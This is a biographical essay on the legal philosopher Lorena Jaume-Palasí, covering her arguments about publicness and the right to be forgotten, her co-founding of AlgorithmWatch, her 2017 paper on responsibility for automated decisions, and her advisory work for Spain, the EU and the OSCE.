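# Lorena Jaume-Palasí: A Professional Biography

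## Legal philosophy in Munich and early work on internet governance, to 2015

Lorena Jaume-Palasí is a Spanish legal philosopher who has worked in Germany on internet governance and the ethics of automated decisions. In 2016 she co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies algorithms with social effects, and she has since advised the Spanish government and European bodies on artificial intelligence. *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*, a profile in the Catalan journal IDEES, ranks her among the most outstanding AI experts in Spain and the Balearic Islands. She came to artificial intelligence from moral philosophy and from disputes about what should be public online. When governments began asking her about algorithms, she already knew the forums where states, companies and campaigners argue over the internet.

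Legal philosophy is the study of what law is, what justifies it, and how legal rules relate to moral ones. Legal philosophers also ask whether privacy ought to outrank free expression, for example, as well as the lawyer's question of whether a court applied a privacy statute correctly. Internet governance is the making of rules, standards and policies for the internet by governments, companies, engineers and civil society. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of algorithms to predict or prescribe human action, or to make decisions about people automatically. In *Virtuelle öffentliche Räume*, the computer scientist Zweig (2016) gave the example of software that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend.

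### Munich and Berlin

The best evidence for her academic work is an undated author profile in *Internet Policy Review*, which lists her as a lecturer and doctoral candidate in practical philosophy (ethics, politics and law) at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. She researched moral conflicts, in which a person or society cannot meet one obligation without breaching another. Her main interest was the legal philosophy of privacy and anonymity. The profile probably dates from around May 2014, when the journal gave the same university in her byline.

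It is unclear whether she finished the doctorate, but the available evidence suggests she did not. When the Spanish government presented its expert group on artificial intelligence in 2017, the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital published profiles of all nine members. That notice, *Integrantes del Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data*, lists doctorates for three of her colleagues but not for her. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) later referred to her as "Ms." Short biographies leave things out, so this does not prove that she never completed the degree, but it gives no grounds for calling her "Dr".

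None of these biographies mentions a first degree or places her at a university in Berlin. The ministry's profile names no university, and the others name only Munich. Much of her policy work took place in Berlin, which may explain any confusion about where she studied.

She did part of that work at the Internet & Society Collaboratory, a Berlin discussion network, where Internet Policy Review described her as "input coordinator" on global internet governance. The Collaboratory published a series of discussion papers in the field. According to P2P Foundation's *Multistakeholder Internet Dialogue*, each issue opened with a proposition by a well-known author, and people from universities, business, government, civil society and the technical community then wrote replies. There is no record of whether she contributed to the series. She also wrote occasionally for iRights.info, a German-language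 outlet on copyright and creative work. Its founder, the journalist Matthias Spielkamp, later co-founded AlgorithmWatch with her and others.

### The case against the right to be forgotten

Her most substantial early text in English attacks a ruling by the European Court of Justice. On 13 May 2014 the court held that people may, under certain circumstances, ask search engines to delete links to pages containing their personal data, as HIIG's *The “Right to be Forgotten” in the digital age* (2014) reported. A Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, had complained to Spain's data protection agency about a newspaper and Google over his personal information. The newspaper could keep the information on its site because it had been legally obliged to publish it, but Google had to remove its links to it.

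Two weeks later Jaume-Palasi (2014), in *'Google Spain case'*, accused the court of privatising the public sphere. She meant that the court had begun to treat something public as private, not that Google would now make the decisions, as other critics complained. A somewhat different version of the piece had appeared in German on iRights.info.

Jaume-Palasí based her argument on the claim that publicness, her word for the quality of being public, ends only where the private life of individuals begins. In her view, once the press has lawfully made something public, no audience is too large for it. She wrote that "a restricted publicness, in itself, is a contradiction".

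She also thought the court had violated every protection in Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers media freedom and the flow of information regardless of frontiers and without interference by public authorities. She argued that data protection authorities would now supervise lawful public data as well as private data, that links would be removed only within Europe, and that newspapers could no longer use search engines to extend their reach. She doubted that the court had the competence to make such a ruling, since the member states regulate free speech and press freedom themselves. She also objected to its statement that privacy and data protection "override, as a general rule" the interest of the public, which seemed to her to rank rights that should be equal.

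In the last part of the essay, she argued that putting an expiry date on public information wrongly assumes that its value to the public only falls over time. Her counterexample was the love letters of nineteenth-century couples, which were private when written but are now material for historians. Peace agreements in the ancient world sometimes commanded people to forget, but historians, artists and writers ignored the command. Liberal democracies, she argued, gave up compulsory forgetting apart from a few devices such as amnesties and time limits on liability. She also noted the irony that the court had published its judgment with the claimant's name in it, so anyone looking up the case would find the facts he wanted hidden.

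The historical points are good. But even if publicness has no upper limit by definition, as she claims, it does not follow that the law must treat a search engine like a newspaper archive. An old notice in an archive reaches people who look for it, while the same notice at the top of the results for a man's name reaches any prospective employer who searches for him. Jaume-Palasí regards this as simply more publicness. A defender of the court could reply that it is a new use of personal data, with its own effects, and that the right applies only in certain circumstances. This reply is less effective against her objection to the ranking of rights, because that objection is based on the court's own wording.

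She did not oppose privacy. The essay concludes that privacy and publicness depend on each other, and she joined the expert advisory board of Code Red, a campaign against mass surveillance. Simon Davies, the founder of Privacy International, set up Code Red after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the American and British intelligence services. EDRi's *Code Red, global initiative to support a reform of security services* (2014) described a steering group of more than two dozen activists from fourteen countries, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Bruce Schneier. The group wanted to create a clearing house for organisations working to reform security agencies, and planned to examine police forces as well as intelligence services.

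Davies also objected to the word "privacy". At the launch event covered in International Journalism Festival's *The launch of Code Red*, he complained that the term was so ill-defined that using it was "like punching at a cloud". It is uncertain when Jaume-Palasí joined the board. EDRi did not include her among the prominent names of 2014, and the earliest dated mention of her seat is in the Spanish ministry's 2017 profile.

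The same profile credits her with a Bucerius fellowship from the foundation of the newspaper *Die Zeit*. So does *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, her speaker biography for RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Neither gives the fellowship's years or subject.

### Publicness at the Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a United Nations forum that discusses internet policy without taking binding decisions, so participants have influence only to the extent that others take up their statements and arguments. The UN Secretary-General convenes it, and Petutschnigg, Heber and Kettemann (2026), in *IGF, Nationale, Regionale, Sub-Regionale & Jugend IGF Initiativen (NRIs)*, define it as a platform for inclusive dialogue among stakeholders. At its annual meeting, officials, company representatives, engineers, academics and campaigners sit on the same panels, often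 in workshops they have proposed themselves. Countries and regions hold their own versions. Between the annual meetings, groups known as dynamic coalitions work on single topics; the IGF traces the first of them to its opening meeting in Athens in 2006.

Jaume-Palasí brought her argument about publicness into this setting. The Dynamic Coalition on Publicness (2017) dated its beginnings to a side event at the 2016 IGF in Guadalajara, Mexico, and its formal admission to the start of 2017. The Spanish ministry and RightsCon call her one of its founders. The coalition's page, Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalition on Publicness (DC-PUB)*, listed nine members from Mexico, Chile, South Africa, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Germany, with Spielkamp among the Germans.

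The coalition defined publicness as the frame, content, interactions and processes that shape the public arena, the public interest and the common good. Privacy concerns a sphere that a person can keep from the eyes of others and from political control, while publicness concerns what is visible in the space people share, to whom, and for how long. Publicness includes free expression and access to information but is broader than both. Societies used to separate private from public largely by geography, with the house private and the marketplace public, but this doesn't work when someone can post on Twitter from bed. The members concluded that the right to be forgotten had ended up in the wrong debate, because it is about the visibility of public information.

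This is recognisably the 2014 position, with one change. The earlier essay treats publicness as a single thing with no outer limit. The coalition's collectively written text allows for many public arenas that differ by language, culture, period and occasion, so an expert seminar and a Friday-night party are public in different ways. This view is more plausible, but it makes the original argument harder to defend. If being public depends on context, moving a newspaper notice into a search result might change its context, which is roughly what defenders of the court's ruling would say.

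The coalition planned to produce a joint statement, a database of court cases, and an international survey of what people regard as public. It announced the statement in March 2017 at RightsCon in Brussels, and in May Jaume-Palasí (2017) asked for signatures on a mailing list. The coalition's members had hoped to launch the survey at the IGF in Geneva that December, but Digital Watch's *Dynamic coalition on publicness* (2017) reports that it was still in draft at a small, informal meeting chaired by Jaume-Palasí. She had brought in Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs day-long citizens' debates in dozens of countries, as a possible partner. The results of its next worldwide debate were due in 2019. The meeting also discussed a joint statement on Indian legislation on the right to be forgotten.

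Not all of her German colleagues shared her view of that right. Jeanette Hofmann, a professor who directed a Berlin institute for internet research, took part in a session with her in Guadalajara. Hofmann said that many people were unhappy with the right as the court had formulated it, but that many also saw merit in reformulating it and reconsidering who should carry it out (Internet Governance Forum, 2016).

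### The German secretariat and the IGF Academy

That session presented the German IGF, where Jaume-Palasí worked as an organiser. Germany had held a national forum since 2008 without a permanent body to run it. In March 2016 its organisers created a steering committee. She served as the committee's secretary, and Reporters Without Borders hosted the secretariat.

She explained the design at Guadalajara. The organisers began with the usual five groups (government, business, civil society, academia and the technical community) and added parliamentarians and young people. They looked for four representatives from each group and ended up with 26 members, too many to act quickly. So they appointed four co-chairs, one for young people and one for each pair of the other six groups. The secretariat sat with the co-chairs to keep the process transparent and fair.

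Amnesty International's German section, the services trade union Verdi and media organisations that had kept away until then all joined. A child-protection campaigner in the audience asked why nobody from that field was on the committee. The members had yet to finish a memorandum setting out their rules, and were considering rotating the seats. IGF-D's *Trust, Responsibility, Networking* (2025) still describes a committee with four members from each group.

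In 2017 she and the coordinator of the Swiss IGF proposed a workshop on internet governance in the German-speaking region for the global forum. The Internet Governance Forum (2017) listed the workshop under her German role. She still headed the secretariat in 2019, according to re:publica's conference biography, *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*.

The same biography credits her with running internet governance projects in Asia and Africa. This almost certainly refers to the IGF Academy, which the OSCE says she co-founded. According to the Internet Democracy Project's *IGF Academy Regional Workshop* (2017), iRights, the organisation Spielkamp chaired, started the academy in March 2016 with the Association for Progressive Communications and LIRNEasia. The German development ministry funded it from a budget for freedom of expression.

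The academy aimed to help people set up or strengthen national forums like Germany's in their own countries. The call for applications, which Koubaa (2016) forwarded to an African mailing list in *IGF Academy Fellowships*, covered Namibia, South Africa, Togo, the Republic of the Congo, Myanmar, Sri Lanka, Bhutan and Bangladesh. There were to be sixteen fellows, two from each country, one with a background in human rights and the other in internet governance. They would receive mentoring, three days of regional training and a funded trip to the Guadalajara meeting, and each was expected to draw up a plan for a national forum. The Asian fellows were still meeting for training in the summer of 2017. That year Jaume-Palasí proposed a workshop with Martin Fischer of the academy on involving governments in internet governance, and the Internet Governance Forum (2017) listed her affiliation as the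 association iRights e.V.

She worked in the same circle, at iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank. Her start date is not known, but Zweig listed her as iRights.Lab staff in June 2016, on a slide introducing the four founders of AlgorithmWatch.

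## AlgorithmWatch, 2016 to 2018

On 4 May 2016 Jaume-Palasí and three colleagues launched AlgorithmWatch at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced the launch in a short notice that pointed readers to a manifesto and a mission statement. The founders had no funding and had not yet set up a company. In June Spielkamp told a session at EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF, that AlgorithmWatch was "not an organisation yet", according to the transcript in EuroDIG's *Signed, sealed* (2016).

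The four came from different fields. Katharina Zweig, a professor of computer science in Kaiserslautern, could test an algorithm from the outside. Lorenz Matzat, a data journalist, had founded the software company lokaler. Spielkamp had reported on digital law at iRights.info for more than ten years. Jaume-Palasí brought moral and legal theory and her contacts from internet governance. *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms*, Zweig's slides for the launch, introduced her as the group's legal philosopher.

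The idea came mainly from Spielkamp, who in *AlgorithmWatch* (2017) traced it to a paper by the American researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos on how journalists can investigate automated systems whose workings are hidden. He told Odenthal (2018), in *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?*, that he had spent years asking donors to pay for workshops on the subject. He then applied with Matzat and Zweig to the Volkswagen Foundation for a project on predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime, but the foundation rejected the application. Matzat reserved the name AlgorithmWatch as a web domain and on Twitter, and the group decided to publish first and look for money afterwards. Jaume-Palasí had no part in the application, so she probably joined between its rejection and the launch.

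Odenthal dates the founding of AlgorithmWatch to the end of 2015, but the organization stated in a later press release that Matzat and Spielkamp founded it in 2017. The later date probably refers to the non-profit company that took over from the informal initiative.

### The ADM Manifesto

The founders wrote their manifesto together, so it is an uncertain guide to what Jaume-Palasí thought on her own. AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto* opens by granting that ADM holds great promise as well as great danger. It then objects that most of these systems are black boxes to the people they affect, and makes five points:

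1. ADM is never neutral. People make value judgements as soon as they decide which data to gather. At EuroDIG, Spielkamp mentioned the outcry when Facebook turned out to use human editors for its trending topics. Critics had apparently assumed that an algorithm working alone would be neutral.
2. The creators of ADM are responsible for its results, and they include more people than the designers. Zweig's launch slides showed a long chain: researchers develop a method, programmers implement it, institutions collect data, data scientists choose what to use, and a company or public body acts on the result.
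3. ADM must be intelligible, so that it can come under democratic control. The German text has *nachvollziehbar*, meaning that someone can follow how a result came about. Publishing the code would not be enough for this. Zweig often told audiences that she could do nothing with an algorithm handed to her without its data or meaningful variable names.
4. Democratic societies have a duty to make ADM intelligible through technology, regulation and suitable oversight bodies. This puts the burden on public institutions instead of on each user. Spielkamp later argued against a single agency for everything digital, on the grounds that financial and medical regulators already know their own fields.
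5. Society has to decide how much freedom to hand over to ADM. The answer may be none in some areas. Spielkamp's example was a self-learning system that grants or refuses visas for reasons nobody can explain, which a society might decide not to use at all.

The manifesto defines ADM as a whole process, from designing the collection of data to acting automatically on the analysis. Spielkamp said the founders had debated whether to include the obvious point that people define the models for interpreting data and making decisions, and kept it for emphasis. The definition is too narrow to cover one of his main examples, the risk scores that American judges consult when deciding on parole. Judges may ignore these scores, so the decision is not automatic.

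AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement* solves this problem by including systems that predict or prescribe human action. It also lists four tasks: to "watch" the effects of ADM on behaviour and point out ethical conflicts, "explain" complex systems to the public, "network" experts from different disciplines and cultures, and "engage" in developing technical and regulatory remedies.

### Her work as executive director

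By mid-2017 Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp were the two executive directors of AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH, and the legal notice in their working paper of that year lists them as such. How they divided the job is unclear. Spielkamp gave most of the surviving accounts of the organisation's origins and funding, which may make his share look larger than it was. The organisation received its first grant about a year after its launch, and by late 2018 its funders included the Bertelsmann Foundation, the Hans Böckler Foundation and the Open Society Foundations.

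Her own documented work consists mostly of writing and of representing the organisation among policymakers. At EuroDIG in 2016, Spielkamp gave the talk and she was the session's reporter. According to the session's messages, regulators should focus on the social and economic effects of algorithms, and transparency should cover how organisations use them instead of how they process data. As reporter she was recording thes​ession's views, but she defended much the same position under her own name a year later.

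### The 2017 election search project

AlgorithmWatch's best-known early project used data donation, in which volunteers let software collect what an online service shows them. It examined the "filter bubble", a term from the activist Eli Pariser, who feared that personalised search and social media would show people only what matched their existing views. Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned the project before the federal election of 24 September 2017, and Spiegel Online helped recruit volunteers.

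*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) describes how volunteers installed a plug-in for the Chrome or Firefox browser. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent the first page of results to a server. People installed the plug-in 4,384 times. After cleaning the data, the researchers had more than eight million records from over 1,500 donors for the last five weeks of the campaign, each record being a single link in a list of results. They discarded about a third of the ordinary search data because an early Firefox version of the plug-in gave every user the same identification number. *Algorithms in the Spotlight*, Elmer's account of Der Spiegel's part in the project, gives a figure of around 4,400 participants, which must be the number of installations.

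The results differed little from person to person. When two volunteers searched for the same politician at the same time, they shared between seven and eight of about nine ordinary results on average. Results for parties varied more. For Die Linke, a left-wing party, two volunteers shared an average of 4.7 out of eight links, and for the conservative CDU 5.4 out of nine. Location probably accounts for part of this, since Google also returned pages of local party branches. The Social Democrats alone had over a thousand different web domains in the results. The first interim report, *Filterblase geplatzt?* ("Filter bubble burst?") by Krafft, Gamer and colleagues, concluded that personalisation by search engines mattered less than many people had assumed.

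That conclusion holds for these sixteen searches but does not extend very far. The volunteers chose themselves, and many were presumably readers of Spiegel Online. Krafft and colleagues thought that a representative group would have produced much the same overlap, though they had no such group to compare. The plug-in also never clicked on anything, and few voters with a particular worry would type only a party's name. *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a 2025 keynote in which Spielkamp acknowledged that the search terms were very generic and the participants not very diverse. Measuring overlap also cannot reveal bias that everyone receives equally, because if Google had shown every voter the same slanted page, the method would have found perfect agreement.

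Credit for these findings belongs to Zweig's group in Kaiserslautern, which analysed the data and wrote the reports, and not to Jaume-Palasí. Matzat's company helped to build the plug-in. AlgorithmWatch approached Der Spiegel and was a project partner, so Jaume-Palasí, as one of its two directors, shared responsibility for AlgorithmWatch's part. None of the reports lists her as an author.

### Who is responsible for an automated decision?

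Her main intellectual contribution in these years was *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* (Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp, 2017), a working paper that developed the manifesto's second point into a theory of responsibility. The Bucerius Lab of the ZEIT foundation paid for the work, which shows that her Bucerius fellowship was for this paper. According to AlgorithmWatch, Kathleen A. Cross translated it into English.

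Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp first reject three ways of building ethics into technology: having a second algorithm supervise the first; setting rules for data processing, such as using data only for a stated purpose; and forbidding certain kinds of data altogether, such as ethnic origin in hiring. They argue that all three regulate programs, while ethics concerns people who act. They add that hiding information can also hide discrimination. For example, if society tried to protect pregnant women by treating pregnancy as purely private, it would have to keep them out of public view, and nobody could see how employers treated them.

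This is a good warning against treating secrecy as a cure. But a ban on asking about pregnancy in a job interview only stops the interviewer from using the answer in the hiring decision. Researchers can still collect the same information to check for discrimination, so the ban does not make pregnant women invisible.

They then argue that to act is to follow an intention, and that people control their intentions when they can give reasons for them. Responsibility therefore comes in degrees, depending on how rational and free a person was. Algorithms have neither reasons nor freedom, so responsibility must lie with the people who design and direct them.

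Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue that machines cannot reason because reasoning is not algorithmic. They infer this from a result of the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under all interpretations. This inference is the weakest step in the paper. The theorem rules out a method that settles every case, which humans also lack, but programs can still prove particular theorems and have done so since the 1950s. The paper's example, "Socrates is a person", depends on facts about Socrates, so neither a human nor a machine could establish it by logic alone.

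Their conclusion doesn't depend on this argument. A court can ask a bank's managers why they adopted a scoring system and make them pay for the damage, but software can't answer a court's questions or pay compensation.

They also extend responsibility beyond those in overall charge. Anyone who can influence a particular step has a duty to intervene, much as a bystander must help after an accident. Where nobody can foresee how a system will develop, those involved should minimise the greatest imminent harm. A diagram in the paper resembles the chain on Zweig's launch slides but adds the society from which a system learns. They say less about how to divide blame among a dozen people who each made a small, reasonable choice, which is where a court would have the most trouble.

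To help with assigning duties, the authors sort algorithmic processes by whom they serve and who can shape them:

| Category | Examples | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Societal frame | Search engines, social platforms, a village square | A small group that others can identify |
| Collective goods | Knowledge, open-source algorithms | The community that uses and maintains them |
| Services people choose | Fitness trackers, music apps | The user, to some degree |
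| Services others use to judge people | Credit scores, visa decisions | A company or authority, with hardly any control for the person judged |

The first two categories make up what Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp call publicness, which clearly reflects her earlier work. Her view of search engines had shifted since 2014, when she defended Google's links. They now described Google as part of the frame through which people reach public life, and asked whether private companies in that position should have special duties.

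They chose predictive policing to show why individual rights are insufficient. Software that uses no personal data might send so many patrols to one district that it comes to look like a no-go area. They argue that no resident has suffered discrimination as an individual, since residents can move, and that data protection law does not apply. The harm is to the district and the city. The point about collective harm is persuasive, but many people in such districts cannot afford to move. European equality law also recognises indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, so the law covers harm to groups more than the paper suggests.

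The paper does not seem to have drawn published criticism. It is hard to tell which parts Jaume-Palasí wrote and which Spielkamp wrote. The account of responsibility relies on the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the account of free will on the sociologist Armin Nassehi, both professors at Jaume-Palasí's university in Munich. This suggests that she wrote much of the theory, but it is only a guess, since Spielkamp has a master's degree in philosophy.

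### The Theodor Heuss Medal and her departure

On 16 June 2018 AlgorithmWatch received a Theodor Heuss Medal in Stuttgart from a foundation that honours civic courage and democratic engagement in memory of West Germany's first president. When AlgorithmWatch (2018) announced the award in March, it quoted the foundation's praise for encouraging debate about criteria for developing artificial intelligence. At the ceremony, according to AlgorithmWatch, the medal was given more broadly for a "differentiated consideration of algorithms and their mechanisms of action". Two youth projects, aula and Jugend hackt, also received medals, and the writer Yvonne Hofstetter won the main prize.

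The medal went to the organisation, which Jaume-Palasí co-founded, and not to her individually. Her 2019 biography for re:publica says she received it herself "for AlgorithmWatch initiative", while *Katharina Anna Zweig Wins 2019 Communicator Award*, a notice from the German Research Foundation (DFG), credits the project and its initiators.

She probably left AlgorithmWatch in the second half of 2018. Her RightsCon biography, which mentions a 2018 honour, still lists her as executive director. At re:publica in May 2019, she appeared as the founder of The Ethical Tech Society. An undated AlgorithmWatch page lists her among the four founders but shows only Matzat and Spielkamp as running the organisation. Its biography of Spielkamp is almost identical to the one printed with Odenthal's interview in October 2018, so she may already have left by then. Neither she nor AlgorithmWatch appears to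 have given a reason in public.

AlgorithmWatch now describes itself as a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich. Spielkamp is still its executive director and, since Matzat's departure (AlgorithmWatch, 2024), the only founder among its shareholders.

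## Advising Spain, the European Union and the OSCE, from 2017

Jaume-Palasí received her first known government appointment eighteen months after AlgorithmWatch launched. On 14 November 2017 José María Lassalle, Spain's secretary of state for the information society and the digital agenda, presented a *Grupo de Sabios* ("group of sages") on artificial intelligence and big data, and she was one of its nine members. By the end of 2020 she had also worked with expert bodies of the European Union and the OSCE and had almost certainly joined a second Spanish one. None of these groups could make rules. Their official papers rarely record who argued what, so her influence is much harder to establish than her participation.

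### The Spanish expert group of 2017

The group was to study the social, legal and ethical implications of AI and big data in companies, public administration and society. According to Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data* (2017), it had six months to produce a white paper, including an assessment of how public bodies and companies were using data. The government would then use the group's recommendations to draw up an ethical code on data for public administration and a code of good practice for companies. The plan was part of a wider digital strategy for 2025, which the government was still writing.

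Three of the nine members worked for large companies: Elena Alfaro at the bank BBVA, and Elena Gil at Telefónica and Nuria Oliver at Vodafone, both telecommunications companies. Four were academics in computer science, economics and civil law, and Miguel Luengo-Oroz was a data scientist at the United Nations. Judging by the profiles that the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital published, Jaume-Palasí was the only member who worked mainly on philosophy or ethics. She was also the only one from an organisation that scrutinised other people's algorithms, which made her a useful counterweight to the three members who were helping to prepare a code for their own employers.

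The press release gives her affiliation as "Universidad de Berlín y Algorithm Watch". Berlin has several universities but none with that name, and the ministry's own profile of her lists no university. The university affiliation is probably a mistake, and it may be the source of the idea that she had an academic post in Berlin.

The planned code on data did not fit well with her own views, since she and Spielkamp had rejected rules for data processing as a way to make technology ethical in their working paper that year. They might have accepted a code of conduct for officials that specified who had to answer for a decision, but not a list of permitted uses of data.

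The white paper was due in mid-May 2018, but there is no sign that it ever appeared. On 1 June parliament removed Mariano Rajoy's government in a vote of no confidence. The new prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, broke up the ministry that had created the group and moved digital policy to the economy ministry. The change of government probably ended the project, although the white paper was already two weeks late by the time of the vote.

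The new government started again in a different ministry. Revista Nuve's *La inteligencia artificial es el fundamento de la llamada cuarta revolución industrial* reported that the science ministry had been working with a group of experts since late 2018 on a strategy for AI research and innovation. The Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades (2019) published the strategy in March. Its recommendations covered public administration data and the ethical use of AI, both of which Lassalle had assigned to the earlier group. It is unclear whether the science ministry used any of that group's work.

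### The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that was to draft ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. AlgorithmWatch had won an institutional seat in an open selection with 500 applications and sent Jaume-Palasí as its representative.

She was one of the 44 members who attended the first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June, according to the European Commission's *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). Commission officials asked for ethics guidelines, a strategy for policy and investment, and regular contact with the European AI Alliance, an online forum that already had a thousand participants. Separate working groups would write the guidelines and the strategy. The officials wanted draft guidelines ready for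 a public assembly in early 2019 and the strategy by that summer.

The members spent much of the day in small groups, first on ethics and then on Europe's competitiveness. The minutes do not identify who said what, so her own remarks are unknown. Some of the discussion was close to her published position. Participants wanted clear responsibilities for developers and users of AI, and compared this to road transport, where manufacturers and drivers have different duties. In their working paper, she and Spielkamp had likewise spread responsibility along the whole chain of people who influence a system.

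She had reason to object to other parts. When a member asked how to define AI, the Commission replied that it meant bringing autonomy into artefacts, and advised the group not to spend all its time on the question. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp had argued that algorithms have no freedom, and based their theory of responsibility on that claim. The two positions are compatible, because an engineer can call a machine autonomous and mean only that it runs without supervision. But in a text about ethics, the word makes it easier to treat the machine as the one that acted.

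The members also thought that citizens should understand AI well enough to decide how to engage with it, which is described in the minutes as "a vital safeguard against misuse". Such understanding is little use to people judged by a system they did not choose, a group the working paper had treated separately. It is unknown whether Jaume-Palasí raised this point in Brussels.

She was involved in the group only briefly. According to an addendum to AlgorithmWatch's announcement, the organisation has not been a member since October 2018. The group published its guidelines in April 2019, so she could have influenced the early drafting at most. AlgorithmWatch did not explain why it gave up the seat. The date fits her departure from the organisation, but AlgorithmWatch could have sent someone else in her place.

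The minutes list her by name under "Members in Attendance" and do not mention AlgorithmWatch, so a reader would mistakenly assume that she held the seat personally. Only AlgorithmWatch's page notes that the membership had ended. A biography that calls her a member of the group without giving dates therefore credits her with guidelines that others finished.

It is unclear what she thought of those guidelines or of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Her earlier work suggests she would approve of some parts of the act and doubt others. The act gives duties to the companies that develop high-risk systems and to the organisations that use them, which matches her view that responsibility belongs to people at each step. It also sets requirements for training data, and she had been sceptical of regulating data as a substitute for regulating conduct. This is a guess based on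 a paper published seven years before the act, and she may have changed her mind.

### Spain's AI Advisory Council

Spain set up a more permanent body, the Consejo Asesor de Inteligencia Artificial, in 2020. The economy minister, Nadia Calviño, signed the order creating it on 8 July, and the official gazette (BOE) published the order two weeks later as *Orden ETD/670/2020, de 8 de julio* (2020). The council was to advise the ministry on AI policy, propose changes to the national AI strategy, and help assess the effects of AI on industry, public administration and society. The order's preamble also included employment, fundamental rights and discrimination in the council's remit.

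The order allowed for 10 to 20 expert members, whom the minister appointed for renewable terms of two years. Members could not work for the ministry or have a contract with it when they were appointed. They were unpaid, though the ministry could cover travel and meals. The full council had to meet at least twice a year, and its reports were not binding.

These rules gave members some independence but little power. The minister could not dismiss them simply for disagreeing. To revoke an appointment for lack of independence, for instance, the full council had to hear the member and find that new circumstances prevented them from acting independently. But the minister chaired the council, called its meetings, decided whether to create working groups and chose their leaders. The minister could also ignore the council's advice, and could appoint other people after two years.

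The council also came late to its main task, the national strategy. According to the order, the strategy was already at a "very advanced" stage when Calviño created the council. The government presented it in December 2020, so members had less than five months to comment on a text that officials had mostly written. No published council report can be traced to Jaume-Palasí.

The evidence that she belonged to the Consejo Asesor is weaker than the evidence for the 2017 group. A biography from Burg Hülshoff, a German arts centre, states that the Spanish government appointed her to the "National Council for Artificial Intelligence" in 2020. This is almost certainly the Consejo Asesor, since no other Spanish body fits both the date and the description. But arts centres usually get such biographies from the people they invite, so this one is not independent confirmation, and no ministry list naming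 her is available.

Other members are easier to confirm. CIT UPC's *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council* (2020) reported that the council had 18 Spanish experts, including Torras, a mathematician who works on robots. DaSCI (2020), a data science institute in Andalusia, announced on 20 July that its director, Francisco Herrera, would join. The gazette printed the order two days later, but the order had taken effect when Calviño signed it.

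It is also uncertain when Jaume-Palasí's term ended. If she joined in July 2020, her first two years ran until July 2022. The only evidence of what happened next is in Herrera's curriculum vitae, published by the prime minister's office (La Moncloa, 2026), which dates his membership to 2021–2023. The starting year conflicts with DaSCI's announcement, so the end date may not be reliable either. If it is right, the council continued beyond its first two-year term, and she may have stayed with it.

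Two later Spanish bodies have similar names, and she does not appear on the published list of either. BOE (2024) published the order for an International Advisory Council on AI, with 5 to 12 members, in June 2024. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) named eleven members, with the sociologist Manuel Castells as chair. They included Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had belonged to the EU group in 2018. Most worked at foreign universities or companies. The council still had eleven experts in May 2025, when it met to discuss technological sovereignty, algorithmic transparency, European regulation and competitiveness, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno reúne a su Consejo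 Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025).

The other is a committee that advises an AI "ideas laboratory" at AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI. La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA*, from April 2026, lists 27 members from universities, public bodies, business, trade unions and civil society. They include Herrera, Torras and Asunción Gómez, a computer scientist from the 2017 group. Spanish governments have gone back to some of the experts who served with Jaume-Palasí. Her absence does not show that she was passed over, since she may have declined or been unavailable.

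### The OSCE expert group on hate speech

The OSCE is a security organisation of 57 states whose mandate includes human rights. Its Representative on Freedom of the Media monitors how those states treat the press and free expression. In 2019 the Representative, the French politician Harlem Désir, started #SAIFE, a project on AI and freedom of expression. Jaume-Palasí chaired the project's expert group on hate speech, according to *Lorena Jaume-Palasí introduces one of the main challenges to freedom of expression*, an OSCE page that accompanies a short video. The page is undated, but its catalogue number falls between those of OSCE documents from March and July 2020.

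The project's experts first met in Vienna on 10 March 2020. OSCE (2020) reported, without naming them, that they discussed a draft paper meant as the basis for later work on a strategy paper and recommendations. Barbora Bukovska of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 wrote the strategy paper, which followed in July, and Jaume-Palasí was one of fourteen named contributors. The paper does not mark which passages came from her group, but its section on hate speech covers the group's subject.

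Bukovska (2020), in *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression*, begins by noting that international law has no uniform definition of hate speech. States must prohibit the most severe forms and may prohibit some others, such as discriminatory threats, to protect people's rights. A third category is lawful, however offensive, though governments may still want to respond to it. Courts classify a statement by considering its context, the speaker's role and the likelihood of harm. Software that matches words and phrases does not take these factors into account, and companies' own rules often omit them too.

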